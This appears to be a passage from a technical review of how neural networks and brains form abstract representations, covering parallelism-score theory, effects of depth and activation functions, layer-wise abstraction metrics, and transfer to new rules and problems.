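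Adding one more unit raises the loss because the unit needs input weights, but it also lowers the loss by reducing the error and the other units' output weights. At the minimum, these effects cancel for every list of activities (one per example) that the network uses, and adding a unit with any other list would not lower the loss. With ReLU units and whitened inputs, the only lists that meet this condition belong to units that are equally active for all examples with one value of one label and silent for the rest.

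PS then follows from the inner products between hidden patterns. Two examples activate a common unit for each label they share, so the inner product of their hidden patterns is proportional to the number of shared labels. The inner product of their label lists is the number of shared labels minus the number on which they differ. The two inner products therefore differ only by a scale factor and an added constant, neither of which affects PS. The label lists are the corners of a cube, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, with parallel edges, so the hidden patterns form such a cube too. Two units per label are enough to build it, so allowing impossible distributions did not change the result.

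The theorem describes the best solution but does not guarantee that training finds it. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, gradient descent did bring the training error to zero and PS close to 1.

### More abstract than the networks and brains researchers have measured

When several examples have the same labels, the optimal hidden layer gives them all the same pattern of activity and discards every other difference between them, an effect known as neural collapse. A linear decoder can't read the exclusive-or of two labels from this layer, just as it can't from the flat square. The theorem can explain why training makes coding directions more parallel, but its solution is more extreme than the representations in the digit network or the monkeys' brains, where many other groupings stayed readable.

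The result extends to inputs that already resemble the labels. Wang and colleagues divide the similarities among inputs into a part that matches the labels and several parts that don't. The proof holds if the matching part is at least as strong as each of the others. Otherwise the parts compete to shape the hidden layer, and in simulations PS could fall well below 1. Labels of unequal size don't cause this problem, because they stretch the cube into a box whose edges are still parallel.

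For networks with several hidden layers, the guarantee is weaker. Wang and colleagues find a solution in which every layer is abstract and show that it is a strict local minimum, so small changes to the weights make it worse. They do not rule out a better solution elsewhere. In recurrent networks with whitened inputs, they find an abstract representation at the last time step.

Wang and colleagues suggest that inputs with no useful structure lead to such an orderly result because the hidden layer can take on the arrangement of the outputs when the inputs fill as many dimensions as possible. They propose that the brain, probably in the hippocampus, recodes its inputs into many dimensions, which would help later areas form abstract representations.

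### Signal, noise and the end of training

Wang and colleagues consider only the solution that training ends with. Yang and colleagues follow the training itself. They use two variables, such as shape and colour, and a linear network, in which each hidden unit passes on its total input unchanged. They call the part of the activity that changes with shape alone the signal direction, and the interaction between shape and colour the noise direction, although this "noise" is not random.

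Let ν be the strength of the noise divided by the strength of the signal, with strength measured as squared length. Their formula for the cosine between the coding directions for shape in red and in blue objects then becomes

(1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

The inputs and the targets (the outputs that the network has to produce) each have their own ν. In the hidden layer, signal and noise grow separately during training. Leaving out constants, each follows the rule

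growth rate of h = h · x · y / (1 + h)²

where h is the strength of that part in the hidden layer, x its strength in the inputs and y its strength in the targets. While h is small, growth is exponential, so the part with the larger product x · y soon pulls far ahead. Once h is large, the rate is close to x · y / h, and h grows in proportion to the square root of x · y. The weaker part therefore catches up somewhat. In the end, the ratio of noise to signal in the hidden layer settles at

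r = √(ν of the inputs × ν of the targets)

and the cosine at (1 − r) / (1 + r).

Suppose ν is 1 for the inputs, which gives a cosine of 0, and 0.25 for the targets, which gives a cosine of 0.6. Since r = 0.5, the hidden layer ends with a cosine of one third. At that cosine, a shape decoder with a 2% error rate on the colour it was fitted to would have an error rate of about 25% on the other colour, assuming equal distances and noise.

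If each target output depends on shape alone or colour alone, the targets' ν is 0 and the cosine ends at 1, whatever the inputs. Wang and colleagues' task has targets of this kind. Inputs without an interaction between shape and colour have the same effect, even with noisy targets, because a linear network can't create such an interaction. An abstract representation can therefore come from the structure of the inputs as well as from the labels.

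### Abstraction can rise and then fall

The starting weights affect the path to the end value, but not the end value itself. The table shows the growth rule applied to the same example, with ν = 1 and ν = 0.25. Signal and noise start at equal strength, so the cosine starts at 0.

| Time (arbitrary units) | Cosine, starting strength 0.001 | Cosine, starting strength 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
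| 10 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| limit | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With small starting weights, the signal grows much larger than the noise during a long exponential phase, and the representation is almost perfectly abstract for a while. The noise then grows relative to the signal, and the cosine falls. With large starting weights, this phase doesn't occur, and the cosine never rises much above its final value.

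Yang and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the product of the two values of ν is less than 1. The smaller the initial weights, the higher the peak and the longer the cosine stays near 1. With very small weights, a network can stay almost perfectly abstract throughout any practical training run, even though its cosine would eventually fall much lower. Flesch and colleagues had already found that the variance of the initial weights affects the learned geometry, and this calculation may explain why.

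The calculation assumes that the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden activity, as if they learned far faster than the other weights. When Yang and colleagues simulated a network in which both layers learned at the same speed, the cosine differed from the prediction early in training but came close to it later. The predicted height of an early peak is therefore less certain than the predicted final value.

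Ordinary image networks show the same effects, at least qualitatively. Yang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on pictures of red or blue cubes and spheres, with an interaction added to make the targets less clean. In one network, the cosine rose during training, then fell and levelled off well below 1. In another set of networks, with 20 random starts per setting, the cosine's peak was lower when the starting weights had a larger variance.

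### Why depth helps

In a linear network with L hidden layers, the end-of-training ratio in the last hidden layer is

r = (ν of the inputs)^(1/(L+1)) × (ν of the targets)^(L/(L+1))

With one hidden layer, this is the square root from before. Each additional layer gives more weight to the targets. In the example, the final cosine is 0.33 with one hidden layer, 0.48 with three and 0.55 with nine, approaching the targets' value of 0.6. Depth raises the cosine here because the targets are more abstract than the inputs. If they were less abstract, adding layers would lower it.

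Abstraction also changes steadily from layer to layer within one network. If all layers contribute equally to the growth of each part, the logarithm of ν changes by the same amount from each layer to the next. With three hidden layers, the cosines in the example would be 0.17, 0.33 and 0.48. In the networks trained on cubes and spheres, the final cosine rose as the number of blocks of layers increased from two to eight. Within the deepest of these networks, later layers were more abstract than early ones.

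### What the unit's response function does

Real networks are nonlinear, and a nonlinear unit can create an interaction even when its summed input has none. Suppose a unit's total input is s + c, where s is +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and c is +1 for red and −1 for blue. The total is 2 for a red square, 0 for a blue square or a red circle, and −2 for a blue circle. Changing the shape changes the total by 2 for either colour. A ReLU turns the −2 into 0, so the shape then affects the unit's activity only for red objects.

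Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this for very wide hidden layers whose totals follow a normal distribution. They show that applying the unit's function multiplies the cosine by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends on the function. The proof covers the ReLU, its "leaky" variant, which shrinks negative totals instead of setting them to zero, and an S-shaped function called erf. If the totals form a perfect square centred on zero, the ReLU lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.47, according to their formula. The erf function leaves it at 1 because it transforms positive and negative totals symmetrically.

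This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that the optimal ReLU layer has a PS of exactly 1. In their solution, each unit's total depends on a single label, so the ReLU has no combination of labels to distort. Yang and colleagues exclude this kind of specialization by assuming that the totals are normally distributed.

The two theories also agree on how far a ReLU network can depart from its inputs. According to Yang and colleagues, clean targets no longer guarantee a perfect result, because the totals become fully abstract only if ν of the inputs is at most 1. When ν is 4, their formula gives a cosine of about −0.08, while a linear network would still reach 1. For two labels, Wang and colleagues' condition on the inputs amounts to the same limit, since the interaction is then the only part of the class averages that doesn't match a label. The limit on ν is higher for a leaky ReLU,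 rising to 9 if it halves negative totals.

These results help explain an earlier experimental finding. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* compared ReLU networks with tanh networks, whose units level off at both ends and closely resemble erf. The networks learned to sort four random clusters of inputs into two classes. The tanh networks took on the geometry of the classes, with high PS and high cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP), while the ReLU networks kept more of the geometry of the inputs. During training, groupings that the networks had not been taught became easier to decode from the ReLU networks and harder to decode from the tanh networks.

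Tanh and ReLU networks differ because gradient descent changes a unit's input weights in proportion to the slope of its activation function. A ReLU has a slope of 1 for inputs it already responds to and 0 for the others, so training strengthens the responses each unit started with. A tanh unit has a small slope for inputs that already drive it strongly, so it learns more from the other inputs in the class. To test this explanation, the experimenters gave the ReLU a ceiling, so that it leveled off at both ends. Networks of these units behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Making the ReLU linear around zero instead had only a modest effect.

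However, when the training inputs were noisy enough, the tanh networks lost their advantage and switched rather suddenly to representations that preserved the input geometry, as in ReLU networks. The difference between tanh and ReLU also appeared in networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers and in convolutional networks that learned to classify photographs, though its size varied.

For these simple inputs, ReLU networks can be as abstract as tanh networks, but after training they often aren't. One likely reason is that the optimal ReLU solution requires each unit to contribute to only one output. In an experiment with two labels, ReLU units with weights to both outputs came to respond most strongly to one of the four clusters. The output weights were fixed in that experiment, but even when these weights are trained, gradient descent without a weight penalty may do little to remove such connections.

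Wang and colleagues extend their theorem to two broad families of activation functions, one that resembles the ReLU and one that is symmetric about zero and includes tanh. In both, the optimal hidden layer becomes abstract as the number of units grows. But with ReLU-like functions each unit responds to one label, while with tanh-like functions most units show mixed selectivity. Individual neurons with different response curves might therefore have quite different selectivity even when their populations have the same geometry.

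### Tests on larger models and on monkeys

If nonlinear functions weaken abstraction, removing one should strengthen it. Yang and colleagues tested this on two trained transformers. They replaced the GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU, with a function that returns its input unchanged, in one block of layers at a time, and measured the activity just after that block.

The first model was DINOv3, a 24-block image model, tested on 4,000 pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres. In every block, removing the GELU raised the cosine for shape or left it unchanged. In the unmodified model, the cosine also rose from earlier to later blocks, in line with the depth law.

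A study of the language model Gemma 4 E2B used 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs for each. Each pair, such as "man" and "hombre", gives a difference between two activity patterns, and the score is the average cosine between these differences. Only the model's last block was changed.

| Gemma 4 E2B, average over 18 directions | Original | GELU removed from last block |
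|---|---|---|
| Cosine between word pairs | 0.207 | 0.242 |
| Accuracy of a decoder on new word pairs | 94.4% | 95.3% |

The cosine rose for all 18 directions. The decoder did at least as well for 17 of them, but its accuracy for French to Spanish fell from 85.0% to 83.8%. These gains are small, and the test is indirect, because the law compares one layer's activity before and after the function, while removing the GELU changes everything the block computes. Changing the same block in some other way would show how much of the gain comes from removing the nonlinearity.

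The decoder is right 94% of the time, even though the cosine is only about 0.2. It was fitted to 40 word pairs, so much of what is peculiar to single pairs averages out. A decoder fitted to enough different cases can transfer well even when the coding directions aren't nearly parallel.

The macaque data come from existing recordings in two visual areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which receives much of its input from V4. Yang and colleagues chose four categories of picture that combine two variables. Boats and tables are artificial, fruits and animals are natural, and only tables and animals have limbs. They compared 88 recording sites in each area.

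| Variable | Cosine in IT minus cosine in V4 | Decoder transfer in V4 | Decoder transfer in IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has limbs | 0.676 | 37.1% | 59.9% |
| Natural | 0.682 | 38.9% | 65.5% |

Both variables are clearly more abstract in IT, as the depth law predicts if IT is closer to the signals that drive learning. Even in IT, transfer is only moderately better than chance. In V4 it is worse than chance for both variables, which suggests that V4 most strongly separates boats and animals from tables and fruits, the third way of pairing the categories. Weakening that separation would raise both cosines, so the two rows are not independent evidence. Four categories are also very few, and testing other sets of four would be a useful check.

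### Where large models depart from the assumptions

Both proofs rely on conditions that large models don't meet. Wang and colleagues assume that each variable has its own output, takes two values equally often, and is independent of the other variables. A language model has no output for most of the variables researchers look for in it, and in ordinary text those variables are correlated and their values aren't equally common. The theorem also needs at least as many input dimensions as training examples, because otherwise the inputs can't be independent in the way the proof requires. Language models train on far more passages of text than they have input dimensions. Finally, the theorem describes the solution that minimizes squared error, while language models train on a different objective and stop before reaching a minimum.

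Yang and colleagues do not assume clean targets, which brings their analysis closer to real models. They note that the targets in next-word prediction may have a considerable ν, because the next word is drawn from a range of possibilities. A low ν in the inputs can compensate for this. They conjecture that ReLU-like functions work well in language models partly because these functions make the result depend more on the inputs, where text has plenty of structure, than on the targets.

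However, Yang and colleagues' exact results cover only two variables in a highly symmetric arrangement, and only networks that are linear or have a single, infinitely wide hidden layer. They acknowledge that deep nonlinear networks are hard to treat in the same way. The theory also leaves out attention, which transformers use to combine information from different words. Predicting Gemma's cosine of 0.207 would require one value of ν for its inputs and another for its targets, and it isn't clear how to define either for text in which thousands of variables overlap.

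## Does abstraction increase with depth in a network?

According to Yang and colleagues' theory, later layers are more abstract if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. The belief that depth brings abstraction is older than the theory, and it didn't originally refer to parallel coding directions. The usual reason for it, given in *Representation Learning* (2012), is that more abstract concepts often consist of less abstract ones. In an image network, early layers may detect edges, which later layers may combine into shapes and then objects. One feature can contribute to many others, and the number of ways to reuse features can grow exponentially with depth.

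Designers also build some abstraction into convolutional networks, the standard type for images. A convolutional layer detects the same small pattern anywhere in the picture. A pooling layer then merges neighbouring responses, so a small shift in the pattern's position makes little difference to the output.

*Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012) applies the idea to brains. Its "Deep Abstractions Hypothesis" is that brains represent higher-level abstractions through deeper computations, which involve more brain areas or more steps within the same areas. But the paper defines a high-level abstraction as a concept that a brain could compute efficiently only through a deep structure, so the link with depth is partly true by definition. Testing whether trained networks become more abstract from layer to layer requires a measure of abstraction that doesn't assume depth.

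### Correlations between layers

Ilin and colleagues developed a measure of abstraction for networks that recognize objects. Using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they studied how correlations between the activity of units in different layers depended on the class of the image. Convolutional and pooling layers affected the representation differently. The abstraction measure tended to rise gradually through the network, with occasional larger jumps. Ilin and colleagues suggest that a jump may mark a qualitative transition between levels of abstraction, but it might instead result from a change in the type of layer.

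Kozma and colleagues continued this work in a 2018 paper for a conference on big data and deep learning. In *Abstraction Project* (2022), the programmer elliottower extended it to networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The code samples units in each layer, 10% by default, and discards those whose correlation with the output is below a threshold, normally 0.75. This measure depends on how closely a layer's activity follows the network's output, so it might be higher in layers nearer the output in any network that does its task well, whether or not the activity has an abstract format.

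### From brain scans to a network metric

Siegelmann, a co-author of the 2018 paper, had already looked for a similar progression in the brain with Taylor, Hobbs and other colleagues. Their 2015 paper, *The global landscape of cognition*, tested whether abstract tasks activate regions farther from the senses. The brain has no numbered layers, so they treated regions as deeper if they had weaker connections to the areas where signals from seven senses first reach the cortex. They divided the brain into 188 regions and estimated these connections using one type of scan that traced bundles of nerve fibres and another that showed which regions' activity rises and falls together at rest. They then sorted the regions by depth into ten groups of about equal size.

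They then used about 17,000 fMRI experiments from two databases, which use some 650 labels for tasks and mental functions. For each label, they calculated the share of reported activations in each of the ten depth groups. "Naming" had 976 activations, of which 78, or 8%, were in the shallowest group. They fitted a straight line to each label's ten shares, and a positive slope means that activations are concentrated in deep regions. Touch and whistling were at the shallow end, and reasoning, language and humour were at the deep end.

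Nearly 500 people judged how abstract the labels seemed, without knowing the results. Their ranking correlated positively with the ranking by slope. It agreed better with depth than with random orderings or other properties of the regions, such as how many connections each has.

Taylor and colleagues caution that something other than abstraction might explain the order, since touch tends to appear at the shallow end and hearing at the deep end. But they also point out that musical tones came out shallow and reading braille came out deep. Even if abstraction explains the order, the result concerns where activity is concentrated, and a region can be very active during abstract tasks without coding any variable in an abstract format.

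*Abstraction Mechanisms Predict Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Gain and Siegelmann, 2019) turns this finding into a measure for artificial networks, the Cognitive Neural Activation metric (CNA). The paper summarizes the brain result as a correlation of about 1 between a task's abstractness and its slope. This simplifies the result, because the strength of the relationship differed between the databases.

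The CNA combines two numbers for each image. One is the entropy of its pixel values:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The program sorts the values into bins, and each p is the share of values in one bin. The other number is the slope of a straight line fitted to each layer's summed input against layer number. The program calculates each sum by adding up the units' total inputs before applying the response function f. The CNA is the correlation between entropy and slope across all the images, so it is high if images with more entropy shift activity towards later layers. In Gain and Siegelmann's illustration, a handwritten 8 has higher entropy than a 1, and the line rises for the 8 but falls for the 1.

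Gain and Siegelmann trained four types of network on six sets of images, and found that the CNA correlated strongly with accuracy on new images across 147 cases. This is surprising because the CNA doesn't use the correct answers. But four types of network and six image sets make only 24 combinations, and the 147 cases include the same networks recorded every 20 passes through the data during training. In the small network that Gain and Siegelmann followed closely, the CNA rose as training reduced the error. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect each network's progress during training rather than differences between finished networks.

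A second version of the metric predicts the gap between a network's accuracy on training images and on new ones. It is the area between the two sets' curves of slope against entropy, multiplied by a measure of how clearly the network separates the training classes. It predicted the gap better than several established metrics, especially when some of the data were pure noise or had shuffled labels. However, it uses the new images, though not their labels, so it has information that metrics based only on the weights and the training data lack.

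### Is a compressible input an abstract one?

In the CNA, an image's entropy is the counterpart of a task's abstractness. Gain and Siegelmann justify this with Taylor and colleagues' definition of abstraction, which refers to compressing information and retaining only what is relevant. They acknowledge that psychological experiments should ideally test whether compressibility corresponds to abstractness, but leave this to future work.

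There are reasons to doubt that they do. The definition describes a process that compresses its input, but the entropy is a property of the image before the network processes it. An image with high entropy is also harder to compress, yet the CNA uses such an image in place of an abstract task.

The entropy of pixel values also ignores how the pixels are arranged. A black-and-white picture with 5% black pixels has an entropy of 0.29 bits, and one with 15% has 0.61 bits. Scrambling the pixels changes neither figure. Random static with equal numbers of black and white pixels has 1 bit, the maximum, so it would count as the most abstract picture.

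In slides on the same work, Gain and Siegelmann present entropy as a measure of how difficult an image is to classify. This interpretation is easier to defend, because a small network trained on handwritten digits made more errors on images with higher entropy. If it is right, the CNA results suggest that accurate networks use their later layers more for difficult images, but they don't show that later layers are more abstract.

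### Removing the finest details

*Absolute abstraction* (Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that abstraction removes details. Its theory describes a representation as a set of features that are either on or off, ordered from coarse to fine, together with the probability of each combination. If a network that has learned about the animals on Earth must then represent animals from many planets without using more features, it has to give up fine distinctions, such as the one between whales and dolphins, to make room for broader ones.

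One step of the theory works as follows:

1. Add a new coarsest feature that is on half the time and is independent of the others.
2. Make the combination with no active features more likely, by just enough to keep the overall entropy at its original level.
3. Remove the finest feature.

Physicists call this kind of procedure renormalisation. Repeating it leads to the same final set of probabilities from any starting point with the same entropy. This end point is closely related to the Hierarchical Feature Model, in which the probability of a combination is proportional to

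e^(−g·m)

where m is the position of the finest active feature, counting from the coarsest, and g controls how rare fine detail is. Orientale Caputo and colleagues measure abstraction by how far a layer's actual probabilities are from this end point. A smaller distance means a more abstract representation.

Greater depth can remove details, but Orientale Caputo and colleagues argue that a network also needs broad training data to become truly abstract. They tested this with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a small layer and then reconstruct it. The distance fell as they added layers and as they broadened the data from images of the digit 2 to images of all digits, letters and clothes. In deep belief networks, an older type that learns one layer at a time, the distance also generally fell with depth and breadth, but at a fixed depth it rose again once the data became very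 broad. The networks were small. Because the units in a trained network aren't labelled by how fine their features are, the researchers had to search for the ordering of units and the value of g that gave the best fit.

### Why these measures and decoder transfer can disagree

Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) depends on how the activity patterns for different conditions lie relative to one another, but the CNA and the distance from the Hierarchical Feature Model do not. If we shuffle the values among a layer's units, differently for each image, the layer's sum for each image stays the same, and so does the CNA, but any common coding direction disappears. If we instead exchange whole patterns between images at random, the probability of each pattern stays the same, and therefore so does the distance from the model, but a decoder fitted to some of the images would no longer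 work on the rest.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose two units copy the same variable, which is on half the time. A decoder can read the variable in the same way in every situation, but the best-fitting Hierarchical Feature Model is 0.94 bits away from their activity, because it cannot give the two units identical activity.

Compression can also make a layer less useful for new tasks. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a 19-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear decoder to each layer. The decoder reached 95% of the network's final accuracy by the seventh layer. The later layers, which they call the tunnel, added little accuracy but reduced the activity to roughly ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. Images of the same class moved closer together, and the classes moved farther apart. Masarczyk and colleagues also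 fitted decoders to ten classes of photograph that the network had not been trained on. In most of their experiments, accuracy on these classes was highest just before the tunnel and fell within it.

This is not a fall in CCGP, because the decoders were fitted to examples of the new classes. A late layer may code the trained classes in an abstract format but lose the details needed to tell other classes apart. The optimal layer in Wang and colleagues' theorem is an extreme case because it keeps only the labels. Whether abstraction increases with depth therefore depends on the variable.

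Not all networks have a tunnel, either. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks and fitted 8,604 linear decoders to their layers. For image sets that a network had not been trained on, they compared decoding accuracy just before the output with accuracy at the best layer. In 39 networks, accuracy just before the output was on average less than 80% of the best layer's, while in four it was at least 95%. Tunnels were weaker when the training images had more classes or higher resolution. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images also raised the average percentage from 64% to 78%. Among the widely used networks they tested that had been trained on the full ImageNet set, only ResNet-50 had a tunnel.

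Harun and colleagues warn against generalizing from simple image sets such as CIFAR-10, which Ilin and colleagues also used. Their experiments and the theory of Orientale Caputo and colleagues both suggest that the breadth of the training data matters, but in different ways. In the theory, broader data make a representation lose fine detail, whereas in the experiments, broader data help later layers keep information that other tasks need.

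### Generalization to new rules, layer by layer

Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, tested directly whether later layers generalize better. They trained networks to classify rows of three panels by the rule each row followed, such as "all the objects have the same shape". They used 35 rules for training and five others for testing. In each test, they took a sample row and two other rows, one with the same rule and one with a different rule, and checked which of the two produced activity more similar to the sample's.

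At the input, this method was wrong 47.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The error fell through the layers of all four networks, but in different ways. Two of them, the convolutional ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, were general image networks. The other two were designed to reason about relations. The Wild Relation Network compares panels in pairs, and the Scattering Compositional Learner applies one shared module to different attributes of the objects. The table describes both a signal-to-noise ratio that closely predicts the error and the number of dimensions over which examples of one rule vary.

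| Network | Signal-to-noise ratio for new rules | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | rises gradually | rise, then fall |
| Vision transformer | rises gradually | stay low, with a slight rise at the end |
| Wild Relation Network | levels off after the pairwise comparison | fall, then rise |
| Scattering Compositional Learner | jumps near the end, then dips | rise, then fall sharply |

Abstraction can therefore increase gradually or in jumps, depending on the architecture. The Scattering Compositional Learner generalized best, with an error rate of 26.8%, compared with 27.0% for people on the same problems. But the number of dimensions did not change with depth in the same way across architectures, so it would be a poor substitute for measuring generalization.

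Shang and colleagues also found that the networks increasingly compressed the new rules into the few dimensions that separated the trained ones. This moved the new rules farther apart relative to the spread within each rule, whereas compression in the tunnel made new classes harder to distinguish. The difference may be because the new rules applied familiar kinds of relation to familiar attributes, so the dimensions the networks kept were still useful. New classes of photograph may depend on details that the network has discarded.

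## Does abstraction help brains and networks learn new tasks?

A decoder that transfers to new conditions shows that a variable has a convenient format, but not that the animal or network learns more easily because of it. An abstract format could let a learner perform a new combination of familiar rules without further training, or it could reduce the number of trials needed to learn a new problem that resembles earlier ones. Ito and colleagues tested the recombination of rules in people and networks, while Goudar and colleagues studied how fast a network learns as it solves hundreds of similar problems in a row.

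### Sixty-four tasks from twelve rules

In Ito and colleagues' task, participants learned which three rules applied and then saw and heard two stimuli, one after the other. Each stimulus combined bars (red or blue, vertical or horizontal) with a tone (high or low, steady or beeping). The sensory rule specified the relevant feature, such as "red". The logic rule ("both", "not both", "either" or "neither") set the condition the two stimuli had to meet, and the motor rule specified a finger. With "both", "red" and "left middle", for example, participants pressed with the left middle finger if both stimuli were red, and with the left index finger otherwise.

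Four rules of each of the three kinds give 64 combinations. Before the brain scan, participants practised four of these for 30 minutes, which together used each of the 12 rules once. In the scanner, they did each of the 64 combinations twice. The analysis includes 96 people.

Participants were right on 84.2% of trials with new combinations of rules and 87.7% of trials with practised ones, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy was slightly higher for new combinations that shared two rules with a practised one (84.9%) than for those that shared only one (83.5%). Ito and colleagues treat this difference as a behavioural sign that people reuse rules. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the high accuracy on new combinations is stronger evidence, since nobody could reach it without applying the separate rules. For ten of the 12 rules, accuracy also rose as people used the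 rule in more new combinations, but general practice with the task could produce the same rise, so this is weaker evidence of reuse.

To look for abstraction in the scans, Ito and colleagues estimated brain activity during the few seconds when participants took in the rules, before any stimulus appeared. They then computed the parallelism score (PS) for each pair of rules of the same kind. For example, "both" and "either" can each be combined with the sensory and motor rules in 16 ways, which gives 16 coding directions to compare. They did this for every region of the cortex, averaging the score over the pairs of rules.

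| Kind of rule | Where PS was significant | Average PS in those regions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | mainly higher visual areas and areas that direct visual attention | 0.15 |
| Logic | mainly frontal and parietal areas | 0.22 |
| Motor | mainly the cortex for movement and touch | 0.29 |

These scores are far from 1, partly because the activity for each combination comes from only two blocks of trials, and independent noise pulls cosines towards zero. But averaging only over significant regions biases the average upwards. Ordinary decoding succeeded in more regions than PS did, so many regions carried information about a rule without representing it in an abstract format, as in the monkeys.

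A significant PS can also have a simpler cause than an abstract rule. Someone who reads "left middle" can start preparing to move that finger at once, whatever the other two rules are, and this would produce parallel directions in motor cortex. A visual area could also respond to the written instruction itself. The logic rules are the most convincing case for abstraction, because "both" doesn't correspond to any particular stimulus or movement.

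### Teaching a network the parts first

People enter this experiment already knowing what "red" and "both" mean. A network with random weights does not, so Ito and colleagues designed "primitives pretraining" to teach it the rules one at a time. The network gets two temporary outputs, "true" and "false", and trains on three kinds of exercise:

1. For motor rules, the input contains only the name of a finger, and the network has to press with that finger. If the input also contains "not", it has to use the other finger of the same hand.
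2. For sensory rules, the input contains one rule and one feature. Given "red" and a red stimulus, the correct answer is "true". Given "red" and a blue stimulus, it is "false". Adding "not" reverses the answers.
3. For logic rules, the input contains one rule and two values of the same feature, such as two colours. "Both" is true if the values are the same and false if they differ, while "either" is always true. "Not both" and "neither" have the opposite answers.

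Training continues until the network is right 99% of the time on all three. In a further stage, the network practises tasks with two rules, either a sensory and a motor rule or a logic and a sensory rule. Ito and colleagues then remove the two temporary outputs and test the network on the full task with three rules.

| Pretraining | Accuracy on the full task, before any training on it | Accuracy on new combinations after training on four |
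|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 29% |
| Single rules (primitives) | 32% | 58% |
| Two-rule tasks | 71% | 87% |
| Single rules, then two-rule tasks | 92% | – |

Primitives pretraining alone barely raises accuracy above the 25% expected by chance. One reason may be that the exercises differ from the full task. In the logic exercise, two blue stimuli make "both" true, but in the full task, "both" with "red" requires two red ones. The network therefore learns from the exercise how the four logic rules relate to one another, but still has to learn how a logic rule combines with a sensory rule. Most of the gain comes from practising such pairs. Learning the single rules first raises accuracy further, from 71% to 92%. But when the networks learned the two-rule tasks first and the single rules afterwards, accuracy on the full task fell to chance, perhaps because the later exercises overwrote what the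 networks had learned.

The last column shows the results of repeating the human experiment with networks, each trained on four combinations and tested on the other 60. With two-rule pretraining, the network does about as well as people, who scored 84%.

Pretraining also reduces the number of examples a network needs. Ito and colleagues trained a network without pretraining on 60 of the 64 combinations until it matched the fully pretrained network. This took up to 4.23 times as many examples as the pretrained network used, even counting those from pretraining. The network then got 96% right on the four combinations it had never seen. Networks can therefore learn to recombine rules by training on enough combinations of the full task, without designed pretraining exercises, which agrees with the results on multi-task training.

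It is less clear how much of this benefit comes from abstraction. Pretrained networks had a higher PS than the others, and PS and accuracy on the full task rose together during pretraining, with a correlation of 0.88. Ito and colleagues conclude that the abstract representations directly helped the networks generalize. However, almost anything that improves with training would show such a correlation. Adding the single-rule exercises to the two-rule tasks raised accuracy by 22 percentage points without a significant increase in PS, so something besides parallel coding directions must have improved.

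The rules are also abstract in the network's input. Each rule has its own input unit, so replacing "both" with "either" changes the input in the same way whatever the other rules are, and PS at the input is 1 without noise. Ito and colleagues added noise when they measured PS, which makes the comparison between networks more informative. Even so, the hidden layers only had to preserve and use a format the researchers had provided.

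To compare the network with the brain, Ito and colleagues gave the fully pretrained network a third hidden layer and grouped the regions of the cortex into sensory, association and motor systems. In the brain, PS was highest in the sensory system for sensory rules, in the association system for logic rules, and in the motor system for motor rules. In the network, PS was highest in the first hidden layer for sensory rules, in the second for logic rules, and in the last two for motor rules.

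The orders match, but each comparison has only three points. Any network that turns stimuli into finger presses might well process sensory rules early and motor rules late. Ito and colleagues made this comparison only for the fully pretrained network, so it doesn't show that pretraining produced the match. The result is still a useful example of abstraction peaking at a different depth for each variable.

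### A network that learns to learn

In an experiment published in 1949, the psychologist Harry Harlow gave macaques a long series of problems, each with two new objects. Choosing the correct object earned a reward. The monkeys improved over a few hundred problems, until they could learn a new one from a single trial. Harlow concluded that they had formed a "learning set", meaning general knowledge about this kind of problem. Psychologists would now call it a schema.

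Goudar and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a recurrent network of 100 units. Each problem has two new pictures, which are random lists of ten numbers, and the network has to learn which of two responses goes with each. It receives a picture for half a second, waits another second, and then responds. After every trial, the learning rule adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Once the network has learned a problem, it starts the next one with the same weights. The objective doesn't reward it for learning future problems quickly.

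The first problem took a few thousand trials and the second a few hundred. The number then fell gradually over the next few hundred problems, following the curve

trials for problem p = a + s · e^(−(p − 1)/τ)

where a is the level at which the curve flattens out, s is the size of the improvement and τ sets how quickly it comes. So "exponential" here means a decline that slows as it approaches a floor. Goudar and colleagues trained 30 networks from different starting weights. The floor was about 21 trials on average, and τ was about 48 problems, which means that the number of trials above the floor shrank by 63% with every 48 problems. They left the first problem out of the fit, because in it the network also has to learn how to keep still and respond at all.

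### Finding what the problems share

Goudar and colleagues looked for the activity that problems have in common by averaging the network's activity across 50 consecutive problems, separately for each response. Activity specific to particular pictures tends to cancel out in the average. For example, suppose that in a toy network with three units, response 1 goes with the activity (2, 1, −1) in one problem, (2, −2, 1) in the next and (2, 1, 0) in a third. The average is (2, 0, 0), which is the part all three share.

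Principal component analysis of the averaged activity then gives four directions that capture at least 98% of its variance. Goudar and colleagues call the space along these directions the decision subspace, and everything at right angles to it the stimulus subspace. Activity in the decision subspace accounted for 89% of the variance across all 50 problems, though it had only about 2.4 dimensions as measured by the participation ratio. The little variance that remained, in the stimulus subspace, was spread over about eight dimensions.

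The shared activity has two parts. One is the same for both responses and follows the timing of the trial, holding back both responses until the signal to respond. The other differs between the two responses, exciting the correct output and inhibiting the wrong one. Together they form the network's schema, which amounts to "wait, then choose one of two responses".

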